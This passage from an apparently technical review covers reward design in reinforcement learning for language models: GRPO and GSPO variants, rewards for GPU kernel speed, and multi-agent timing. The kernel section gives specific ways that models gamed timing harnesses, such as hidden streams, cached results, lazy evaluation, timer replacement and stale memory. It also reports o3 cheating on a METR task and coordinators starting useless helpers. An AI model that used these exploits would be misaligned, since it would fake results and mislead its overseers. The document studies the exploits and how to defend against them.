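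The choice may depend on why lengths differ. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between a brief mode and a long one. It uses token averaging because GRPO's rule would give weaker updates to the tokens of the long mode, which handles the hardest problems. *EviRover* (2026) argues against token averaging for agents, whose attempts occasionally run very long. If nine attempts take 1,000 tokens each and a tenth takes 50,000, token averaging gives the tenth about 85% of the weight in the update.

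### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Dr. GRPO and DAPO change how an algorithm averages the pushes on tokens. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team instead changed the ratio that corrects for out-of-date answers. Their principle is that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The reward is for a whole answer, so they argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer too.

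"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that GRPO misuses importance sampling. Weighting samples by a probability ratio corrects for an outdated model only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one sampled token at each position. According to the paper, the ratios therefore add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse.

Clipping each token also does little to limit how much the whole answer's probability can change. Suppose the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the answer has ten tokens. If every token's probability falls to 0.8 times its old value, the answer's probability falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, times what it was. If every token's probability rises to 1.2 times its old value, the answer's probability rises to about 6.2 times what it was. For 100 tokens, the upper figure is about 83 million. Real updates don't push every token to the edge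 of the range in the same direction, but the clipping rule would allow it.

GSPO uses a single ratio,

sᵢ = (probability of the answer now / probability when written)^(1/Tᵢ),

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If sᵢ leaves the permitted range in the direction of the push, the whole answer drops out of the update. Without the exponent 1/Tᵢ, a few unusual tokens could make the ratio jump, and answers of different lengths would need different ranges.

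Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of the many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts active for a given answer changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely. Training with GRPO worked normally only if the software recorded and reused the original choice of experts.

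GSPO trained stably without this workaround. It achieved higher rewards and better results in maths and programming than GRPO with the same amount of computing, although it clipped about 100 times as many tokens. The Qwen team used it for its Qwen3 models, and others have since adopted it. For example, *Thomson* (2026) recommends it for mixture-of-experts models and uses it on attempts written by versions of the model up to five updates old.

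GSPO matches the unit of the ratio to the unit of the reward, but it does not remove GRPO's length factor. In its formula, the push on each token is sᵢ·Aᵢ/Tᵢ. When sᵢ is close to 1, each token in a wrong answer still gets about −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000.

Matching units may not explain GSPO's success either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes two versions of GSPO, one of which still clipped whole answers but did not multiply updates by sᵢ. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from discarding outdated answers. This is plausible because Zheng and colleagues set the clipping range at 0.9997 to 1.0004, and multiplying an update by a number that close to 1 barely changes it.

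### The case for token ratios

The undated post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* defends using a separate importance ratio for each token. If the current model has just written the answers, all ratios are 1, and it makes no difference whether we treat an answer as one action or many. The choice matters only when the answers come from an older version of the model.

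In that case, the exact correction is the product of all the token ratios. Its variance grows exponentially with length, because one unusual token can make the whole product huge or tiny. Token ratios give a biased but steadier estimate. As *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows, this estimate is a first-order approximation to the exact one:

w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T ≈ 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (w_T − 1).

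For ten tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is 1.105 and the sum approximates it as 1 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.10. With ratios of 1.2, the product is 6.2 but the sum gives 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. Token ratios therefore work well as long as the model stays close to the version that generated the answers. On this view, GRPO has the same objective as an algorithm that works with whole answers, and it uses tokens as its unit for practical reasons.

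GSPO isn't exact either. If every token ratio is 1.001, sᵢ is 1.001 for any length of answer, but the answer's probability has risen by 11% if it has 100 tokens and by 172% if it has 1,000. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a single ratio hides differences between tokens and often needs a narrow clipping range, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) raises a similar objection and proposes using segments of an answer, which are a unit between single tokens and the whole answer.

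In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested where token ratios fail. They used each batch of answers for 1,024 updates, where four is typical. When they clipped the ratios at 0.8 and 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to wrong answers containing a token that the current model had made extremely unlikely, with a ratio below a threshold such as 0.0001. A token's ratio doesn't reflect whether the current model would still write the tokens before it. Training therefore kept adjusting all the tokens after the unlikely one, although the current model would rarely reach them. Ignoring only the unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but ignoring the tokens after them did.

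The final method keeps the token ratios and discards any wrong answer that contains such a token. It matched or beat ordinary GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and cut training time by about a third. So token ratios can work even on very old answers if a separate rule checks each token's context.

### Clipping and length

A fixed clipping range also treats long and short answers differently. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the log probability of an answer changed between the old and new models. The standard deviation of this change grew as about 0.03 × √T, where T is the answer's length, as expected from a sum of many small, mostly independent changes.

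The tested version of RLOO puts a fixed limit on the ratio for the whole answer, so it clips long answers more often. GSPO clips short answers more often, because it takes the T-th root of the ratio, where T is the number of tokens, and this makes the permitted change in the ratio's logarithm proportional to T. At GSPO's original upper limit of 1.0004, the logarithm can rise by 0.04 (about 0.13 standard deviations) for an answer of 100 tokens and by 4 (about 1.3 standard deviations) for one of 10,000. Of the answers that move in the direction of the push, GSPO would clip most of the short ones and keep most of the long ones.

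Mao and colleagues therefore made the limit grow with √T in a method they call FSPO. They measured unfairness as half the average relative difference between the share of answers kept at each length and the overall share. It was 0.264 for GSPO, 0.162 for RLOO and 0.037 for FSPO.

RLOO's answers eventually grew very long and filled up with padding, perhaps because clipping removed the long wrong answers that would have taught the model to stop. GSPO's answers lengthened slowly, especially with the smaller model. FSPO reached the best accuracy on the larger model with answers of moderate length. Giving RLOO a much wider clipping range did not help, which suggests that FSPO's advantage does not come from looser clipping alone.

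Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, saw GSPO fail in the opposite direction. When they used each batch for four updates, answers grew to nearly 3,000 tokens, and the reward then collapsed to zero at around step 1,200. They blame a feedback loop in which long answers avoid clipping, gain influence over the updates and make later answers longer. Their version of GSPO summed the pushes on tokens instead of averaging them as the original formula does, which gave long answers more weight. This may be why they saw answers grow when Mao and colleagues did not.

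Length alone did not cause the collapse, because the researchers' own method, VESPO, wrote stable answers of 5,000 to 6,000 tokens. VESPO uses the ratio W for the whole answer, without taking a root, and multiplies each update by

W^c₁ × exp(c₂(1 − W)).

This factor is 1 when W is 1 and decreases smoothly as W becomes very large or very small. When Shen and colleagues added GSPO's root to their own method, training broke down around step 350. They take this as evidence against adjusting the ratio for length. But the root also brings every ratio close to 1, where the formula hardly suppresses anything, so either a length bias or weaker protection against outdated answers could have caused the breakdown.

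The table compares accuracy in the two sets of experiments. Each row averages several maths tests, and the tests differ between the two papers.

| Experiment | GRPO | GSPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.1% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.8% | 25.1% | 26.8% |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 54.4% | 59.0% |
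| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.9% | 55.3% | 66.9% |

GSPO beat GRPO in four of the five rows, by at most two points. Its lead was larger in some of Shen and colleagues' other runs on the 30B model, at about six points with four updates per batch, but it fell behind GRPO with 32 updates. The new methods beat both, but their designers ran each comparison. On the 1.7B model, RLOO scored 29.4%, slightly above FSPO.

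### Answers that finish first

An answer's length can affect training before the algorithm calculates any updates. Many developers now generate answers and train on them at the same time, on separate machines, so that processors don't sit idle while the longest answers finish. Each training batch contains a fixed number of answers, but longer answers take more time to generate. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds and a 10,000-token answer takes 200. If the trainer uses whichever answers finish first, its earliest batches contain only short ones.

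This bias is strongest at the start. Once the first long answers start to finish, the mix of finished answers approaches the mix that the model writes, but the early batches may already have changed the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) warns of overfitting to very short answers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model could learn a false connection between length and reward.

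The DeepSeek developers discard some of the short answers that finish early. They also limit how many answers from each dataset the system generates at once, which indirectly controls the mix. For Solar Open 2, the system generates enough attempts for several batches before the first update, so that long ones have time to finish. It then groups the attempts by length and takes one from each group for every training batch. Neither report measures how much the bias would have changed the model's answers without these steps.

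*SortedRL* (2026) describes a system that sorts answers by length to speed up training, in batches that go short, short, long. At similar accuracy, its models wrote longer answers than models trained in the ordinary way. The order in which answers reach the trainer can therefore affect length, but training on short answers first doesn't always make a model write short answers.

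## Seconds and source code: rewarding programs for running fast

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and faster GPU programs make them cheaper to train and use. Several groups have therefore trained language models to write such programs, with a reward based on running time. The model chooses the tokens of the source code, but the reward depends on how many seconds pass between two events that a test program records.

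### From source code to a speed-up

A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Much of this research uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a slow but correct reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and the model must write a faster one with the same output. A test program, called the harness, runs both, compares their outputs and times them.

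Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used the speed-up as the reward:

r = (time of the reference) / (time of the new program).

The reward for a correct program is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new program takes 8, the reward is 1.25. An incorrect program scores 0. The reward has no upper limit, because it grows as the new program's measured time approaches zero, and a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds earns a reward of 100.

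The conversion rate here is the number of measured seconds per calculation. Better code lowers it by making the calculation faster. A program can also exploit the measurement by moving work outside the timed interval, which lowers the rate but leaves anyone who needs the result waiting just as long.

### How work escapes the clock

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. KernelBench's harness put a start mark in the main stream, ran the program, put an end mark in the same stream and measured the time between them. This is accurate if the program does all its work in the main stream. But a program can open a second stream and run the calculation there. The main stream is then almost empty, so the GPU reaches the end mark long before the calculation finishes.

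The harness waited for all the streams to finish only after it had recorded the end mark. By the time it compared the outputs, the calculation was complete and the result was correct.

Programs can also avoid work during timing because a harness runs each program many times to average out random variation. A program can calculate the result once, store it, and return the stored copy in every timed run. A third method is lazy evaluation, in which the program returns an object that looks like a result, but the calculation starts only when the harness compares the outputs, after timing has ended.

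In all three cases, the clock correctly measures the time between two events, but that is no longer the time the calculation takes.

### Eighteen times faster on paper

Li and colleagues trained their model with GRPO on KernelBench tasks. In their initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) hid work in extra streams, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, a figure they call entirely artificial.

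After they closed this gap and several others, the average speed-up was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. If the speed-up of 18 was an average over all 250 programs, and the 168 programs without extra streams averaged 3.12, the other 82 must have averaged about 48. Even genuine extreme values can have a large effect on an average of ratios. The fastest program in the final results had a speed-up of 120, which alone adds 0.48 to the average.

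These programs came from a model being trained with reinforcement learning, so they are stronger evidence of an exploited unit mismatch than any of the experiments with length rewards. The score could spread the exploit in two ways, because it determined both the policy updates and which earlier programs the model saw as examples in its prompt. The selection rule favoured high scorers, so the model was more likely to be shown a program with a false speed-up than one without.

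Li and colleagues took several steps that guard against random error in their timings. They reserved a GPU for each test, ran the reference and the new program in random order for 30 minutes, and discarded results that varied too much. If a speed-up exceeded 3, they repeated the test on a second GPU and required the two results to agree within 10%. These steps would not expose hidden streams, because a program that hides its work gets much the same false time on every run and on both GPUs.

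### The rejected submissions in SOL-ExecBench

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) counted several kinds of exploit separately. The benchmark, from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 235 GPU tasks taken from 124 AI models. The researchers ran AI agents on every task in rounds, and each round could build on valid programs from the last. This search for fast programs did not use reinforcement learning, so it shows what agents do in pursuit of a speed score but not what training would reinforce.

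The harness and an AI judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for gaming the test. The table groups them by kind of fault, with shares calculated from the published counts on the assumption that each submission belongs to only one category.

| Fault | What the programs did | Submissions | Share of rejections | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit mismatch | Hid work in other streams (100) or reused stored results (67) | 167 | 28% | 4.1% |
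| Tampering | Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 23% | 3.3% |
| Gap in the correctness check | Calculated with lower precision | 259 | 44% | 6.4% |
| Other | Three rarer exploits | 29 | 5% | 0.7% |

Running work on hidden streams and reusing results are unit mismatches because the timer is accurate but does not cover all the work, whereas replacing the timing functions is tampering.

The rarer exploits were a PyTorch feature for running tasks in parallel, background threads, and programs that stopped calculating once they had passed a check. The first two do work that the timer doesn't measure. If all 29 counted as unit mismatches, the share of rejections in that category would rise to 33%.

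Lower precision is the largest category and the hardest to classify. A GPU can work faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so a program can calculate in 16 bits and convert the result back at the end. The measured speedup is real, but the output check is at fault because it accepts a less accurate result than the task asked for. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on some tasks if the result stays within tight limits, so the number of such exploits depends on where they set those limits. Without this category, unit mismatches make up 51% of the remaining 330 rejections and tampering 41%.

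One of the hidden-stream cases could easily have been an accident. CUDA Graphs, a feature of NVIDIA's software, records a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. The recording uses its own stream, but this submission's kernel ran in a different one. The first pass computed the correct output and left it in memory, but the recording was empty, so every timed replay did nothing and finished almost at once.

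The 4.1% for unit mismatches is much lower than the 32.8% in CUDA-L1, but the two figures aren't comparable. The CUDA-L1 harness rewarded the exploit, while Lin and colleagues' harness rejected it. Lin and colleagues also counted every submission the agents made, about 17 per task, while CUDA-L1 counted one program per task.

Choosing the fastest program makes rare exploits common. If 4.1% of submissions contain a unit mismatch and these are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of 17 submissions contains one is

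1 − 0.959¹⁷ ≈ 0.51.

Without any defences, an exploit could therefore have won on about half of the tasks. The real figure would probably be lower, because exploits tend to cluster on particular tasks.

### Programs that get past the correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with an evolutionary search for faster kernels. Import AI (2025) reports that the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside analysts could not confirm these speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

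Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists an exploit that may be similar. The program does nothing, and the harness reads its output from a reused region of memory. If that region still holds a correct result, the program passes. Its very short running time is measured accurately, so better timing would not prevent the exploit, but clearing the memory before each run would.

A model can also earn a speed reward by copying. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speed-up. A copy of the reference program has a speed-up of 1, so it earns 1.3 points, while an original kernel with a small bug earns 0. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, for example by writing code that ran it after an error. The final version used a stronger model and gave no points to programs that called PyTorch's own operations.

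In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) found six types of exploit, all ways to avoid writing a useful kernel. In one, the program ran a custom kernel that only added zeros to the data. Neither they nor Baronio and colleagues report timing exploits. That doesn't prove there were none, but Baronio and colleagues' final average speed-up of 1.10, taken from the best of 16 attempts per task, makes false speed-ups like those in CUDA-L1 unlikely.

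Models take similar shortcuts in longer programming tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a task that requires a model to speed up a training script. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs, and in one of them it wrote that real training was "unnecessary for scoring". BlueDot, in its account of the same experiment, reports that clearer instructions against copying a finished model did not help. When o3 was warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three runs out of ten. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, though the experiment's author considers the remedy brittle.

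A larger estimate comes from GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, an AI judge classified an average of 30% of solutions as reward hacks. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of attempts were hacks that passed them. These rates depend on the judge, which the developers tuned by checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand. The rates also cover all kinds of hack, so they do not show how many involved the timing measurement.

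### Limiting what an exploit can earn

Some rewards have an upper limit, which reduces what a false time can earn. Tehrani and colleagues put the speed-up s through a sigmoid:

r = σ(1 + s − 1.8).

Lin and colleagues compare the measured time T with a good existing program's time, T_b, and with T_min, an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows:

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

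A program that matches the existing one scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. With T_b = 100 and T_min = 50, for example, a time of 75 scores 0.67.

The table shows the reward each formula gives a program that is only as fast as its comparison program, both when it is timed correctly and when hidden work makes it look 18 times faster.

| Formula | True score | Score with a false 18-fold speed-up |
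|---|---|---|
| Plain speed-up (CUDA-L1) | 1 | 18 |
| 0.3 plus speed-up (Kevin) | 1.3 | 18.3 |
| Sigmoid (Tehrani and colleagues) | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Distance from the hardware limit (SOL-ExecBench) | 0.5 | at most 1 |

An upper limit on the reward does less than the table suggests if the trainer uses GRPO, because standardising the rewards can cancel its effect. Suppose one of 16 programs cheats and the other 15 have equal scores. The cheating program's advantage is √15, about 3.9, whether the rewards are 18.3 and 1.3 or 1.00 and 0.55. The limit helps more when the other programs' scores differ, because without it a reward of 18 would make the difference between 1 and 2 negligible.

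Li and colleagues instead standardised the rewards and clipped them at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. GRPO then standardised the rewards again, which would completely undo the clipping in the example with one cheating program. They justify 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up over PyTorch is already significant, but in the formula 1.5 is a number of standard deviations, not a speed-up.

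### Keeping the work inside the interval

The direct fix for hidden streams is to wait for all of them before recording the end mark. Li and colleagues changed the harness to do this after finding that instructions in the prompt were not enough. The fix works for streams that the harness can find, but it does not address stored results or work that begins after the end mark.

Lin and colleagues went further and banned extra streams. Their harness also counts background threads, since a thread may not yet have sent its work to the GPU when the harness checks. The ban rules out some legitimate programs that use several streams to run independent calculations in parallel. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect the large kernels in language models to gain little from running in parallel.

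A harness can catch programs that reuse stored results by giving them new inputs and comparing each output with the correct one. In CUDA-L1, however, some programs looked up stored results by the input's memory address. When new data arrived at an old address, the program returned the old output, which in a few cases was close enough to the correct one to pass. Lin and colleagues' harness therefore copies the inputs to a new address before every run. It also tests correctness several times with random inputs.

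Lazy evaluation needs a separate check. Both groups require the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array, not a special object that can postpone its calculation. Li and colleagues also check that the output occupies memory when timing ends.

None of these steps protects the timer itself. To detect tampering, Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses. They also run each submission in a separate process so that it cannot affect later ones.

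An AI judge reads the source code for exploits that these checks miss. But some submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, which is hard to inspect by reading the source. New exploits still appear, so people review any program that might become the new baseline.

### A speed no chip can reach

A harness can also check whether a measured time is physically possible, without knowing how a program might have cheated. Lin and colleagues calculate the minimum time as the larger of two numbers:

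T_min = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second).

A program can't finish in less time than the chip needs to do the arithmetic at full speed, or in less time than it needs to move the data. In one example, a program has to move about 126 MB, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds at 8 TB per second, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds. If the measured time is below 0.06 milliseconds, either the measurement or the estimate is wrong, and someone should investigate.

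This check can catch hidden streams, stored results and altered timers, but only if the reported time is faster than the hardware allows. If a program without an exploit takes 3 milliseconds on this task, one with an exploit could report 0.3 milliseconds and still be five times slower than the limit. Many programs have this much room between their real running time and the limit. Lin and colleagues note that a kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows.

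The check can also flag legitimate programs. On one KernelBench task, the reference builds a large matrix that is zero except on its diagonal, then multiplies it by another matrix. The CUDA-L1 model produced a program that instead multiplies each row by a single number, which made it 64 times faster. A limit based on the operations in the reference would probably have made this speedup look impossible. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can miss such shortcuts.

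Even a real speed-up may have little practical value. Tehrani and colleagues report that the original KernelBench included tasks that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant or by skipping redundant steps. They removed these tasks from their version.

### Timing from outside

In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure the time a user would wait. They took 31 tasks from changes developers had made to PyTorch, vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. They insert the new kernel into the full software, which then runs a language model. A separate program sends requests to the model and measures the time to the first token and the average time for each later token.

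They argue that this setup defeats all the main kinds of exploit. Hiding work either still delays the response or makes it wrong. Reusing stored results fails because the kernel runs thousands of times on changing data, so old outputs would soon spoil the model's answers. The kernel cannot replace the timer, which runs in another process. This reasoning is sound for the exploits they consider, but they did not measure how often models tried them or whether any succeeded.

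The full system is also a better test of numerical precision. One AI-written kernel added numbers in a different order from the original and rounded them differently. The errors were small enough that the kernel passed every test run on it alone, but they built up over many layers and thousands of generated tokens and lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K. Across five AI models, 43% of attempts passed all the kernel tests, but only 19% also preserved the language model's accuracy and speed.

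The main weakness of outside timing is that it hardly registers small improvements. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, making it twice as fast shortens the response by 2.5%, and making it 10% faster shortens it by only 0.5%. Timings in *RealisticTritonBench* varied by about 1% between repeated runs, so the second improvement would be too small to distinguish from noise. The average speed-ups were close to 1, at 1.06 for the first token and 0.96 for later ones, partly because the comparison was with code that experts had already reviewed and accepted.

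A reward based on outside timing would therefore give a model little to learn from unless each test ran for a long time. A developer could instead train on kernel times and use the full system to audit the fastest programs.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* audits agents by comparing their scores on visible tasks with their scores on held-out tasks. This can expose a program that works only on familiar tasks, but it would not expose hidden streams if the same faulty clock timed both sets.

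## Total steps and elapsed time: language agents that work in parallel

Some language agents can start helper agents, give each one part of a task and combine the results. The computing bill depends largely on the total number of steps that all the agents take. The user's waiting time depends on when the last helper whose result is needed finishes.

Suppose a task has ten subtasks of 20 steps each. A single agent takes 200 steps, and the user waits for all of them. Ten helpers working in parallel also take 200 steps in total, but the user waits for only 20, plus the time needed to hand out the work and combine the results.

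Working in parallel can also raise the total number of steps. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes subtasks, which are all needed, from trials, which are alternative attempts at the same problem. If the ten pieces of work are trials and the third one succeeds, a single agent can stop after 60 steps. Ten helpers cut the wait to 20 steps but take 200 in total. Trials are common in hard problems. In all nine models the paper examined, they made up over half of the reasoning steps that could run in parallel on a set of very difficult exam questions.

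### Critical steps

Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to coordinate helpers. The model can act directly, for example by searching the web, or create helpers and assign them subtasks. Kimi's announcement gives a maximum of 100 helpers and 1,500 steps.

The technical report, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), measures waiting time in critical steps. It divides an episode into stages. In each stage, the coordinator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of helpers that run side by side. The measure is

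critical steps = sum over stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest helper).

In the example, the coordinator might take one step to start the helpers and one to combine their results, making 22 critical steps and 202 total steps. If one subtask takes 60 steps instead of 20, the critical steps rise to 62 and the total to 242. Splitting the long subtask would shorten the wait, but adding an eleventh helper for another subtask would not.

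Kimi Team limits critical steps instead of total steps during training. This limit gives the coordinator little reason to start useless helpers, but it doesn't discourage starting them either, because a helper that finishes before the slowest one adds no critical steps.

Critical steps also vary in duration. A step is one tool call or one interaction with the environment, but one call to Kimi's search tool can include several queries, and one call to its code tool can run a long script. A policy could therefore reduce its number of critical steps by packing more work into each one, much as a model under a token penalty can write more densely. The report gives no evidence that this happened.

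### Working alone and starting useless helpers

Only the coordinator learned during this training. The helpers were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training algorithm treated their results as observations. Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each agent did.

The coordinator's reward had three terms:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf.

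The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. With that term alone, training can end with the coordinator doing everything itself, which Kimi Team calls serial collapse. This is plausible if an untrained coordinator delegates so badly that it scores lower with helpers than without them. The first term, r_parallel, therefore rewards the coordinator for starting helpers.

The coordinator can exploit that reward by starting many helpers without dividing the work usefully. Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and classifies it as reward hacking. The term r_finish, which rewards subtasks that helpers complete, is meant to prevent it. But a coordinator could still earn both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks that always succeed.

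Kimi Team gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the result earned reward by the end of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, explains that this stops the coordinator from collecting reward for excess helpers or padded work. It notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the method. It is therefore unclear how often spurious parallelism occurred or how much r_finish helped.

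*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on the number of calls the coordinator makes per round. It adds soft budgets for tokens and tool costs, which discourage useless calls.

### Time saved and accuracy gained

On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, Kimi K2.5 reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster with helpers than without. The saving grew with the target score. Accuracy was also higher with helpers on all three tests that Kimi Team reports.

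| Test | One agent | With helpers |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the coordinator could take up to 15 steps and each helper up to 100, so 20 helpers could have taken 2,000 steps between them. Kimi Team does not give the total steps or tokens for these results, so we don't know how much computation the faster answers took.

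Part of the gain on BrowseComp came from extra memory. The single agent failed automatically if its history exceeded 256,000 tokens, while each helper had a separate history. When the single agent could discard old history, it scored 74.9%, which cut the helpers' lead from 17.8 points to 3.5.

### More helpers do not always save more time

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks, measuring how many helpers each ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time. Unlike in Moonshot's training, the coordinators could not do any of the work themselves and chose their helpers from a pool of other models.

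Gao and colleagues define the time gain as the time the work would take in sequence, divided by the time it actually took. This ratio would make a poor reward. Ten helpers that run in parallel for 20 seconds each have a gain of 200/20 = 10. Adding ten more that repeat the same work would raise the gain to 400/20 = 20, but the user would still wait 20 seconds.

A reward can avoid this problem by charging for the wait itself. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, use

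R = λ_S·(S/S₀) − λ_t·T − λ_c·C,

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the waiting time in seconds and C is the total cost in dollars. S₀ is a minimum average accuracy. When accuracy falls below it, the training program raises λ_S so that correct answers count for more.

They also adjust the time penalty for each agent call. A call on the slowest chain of work gets the full penalty, and other calls get less because speeding them up would not shorten the wait. For example, if the slowest chain takes 20 seconds, a call whose longest chain takes 5 seconds gets a quarter of the penalty.

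On GSM8K, the method took 11.7 seconds per question, while the fastest of three earlier multi-agent methods took 32.3. Accuracy was about the same, and cost fell by 57%. Since cost fell nearly as much as time, most of the time saved probably came from doing less work rather than from doing more of it in parallel.

### Deadlines in seconds

A user who needs an answer within five minutes sets a limit on elapsed time, but the model chooses tokens. Generation speed depends on the hardware and how busy it is, and tool calls add delays. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds, and a 50-second tool call raises the total to 70 seconds.

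*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these delays can change which model is best. Models of different sizes were given the same amount of time to play text-based games. When the game responded at once, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions on one game, because its speed let it make more moves. With a delay of about 50 seconds per call, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best.

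A language model has no internal clock. *ChronoState* (2026) points out that a token's position in a text does not indicate how much time has passed, so it gives the model elapsed time as a separate signal. An early study, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), found that models wrote shorter answers when users said they were in a hurry, which a model can do without knowing the time. The effect varied with the model and the task.

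Negotiations are a harder test because the agents have to make concessions before time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words per minute. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when it knew only the total time, and in 32% when every message included the time left.

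With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. The timed negotiations without updates lasted 6.7 turns on average, so most pairs had time for at least five turns, which was enough under a turn limit. The model could negotiate, but it did not adapt its concessions to a limit in seconds. A repeated reminder to act with urgency, with no numbers, worked better than the countdown, so not knowing the exact time wasn't the only obstacle.

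### Working for a requested time

Newer agents can do better when they have access to a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. The table shows how closely they kept to these periods, and its last column compares runs of the same task.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
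|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request. In a smaller experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's software and found that most of the gap between them came from the models rather than the software.

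The agents relied heavily on timestamps and similar clues to judge elapsed time. When asked how long a finished run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07, but by a factor of 5.38 after the researchers removed these clues from the record.

An agent can also finish on time without making good use of the time. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished in 14, and rechecked earlier work in 74. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. The sleeping shows how a policy could exploit a reward for working a set time, though it is not evidence of reward hacking, because the agents were following an instruction.

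### Training to meet a deadline

Ma and colleagues trained a model with a reward that includes such a payment. A late answer earns 0, and a wrong answer that arrives on time earns a small fixed amount, r_f. A correct answer that arrives on time earns

r_f + r + λ·sin((π/2)·(t/T_max)),

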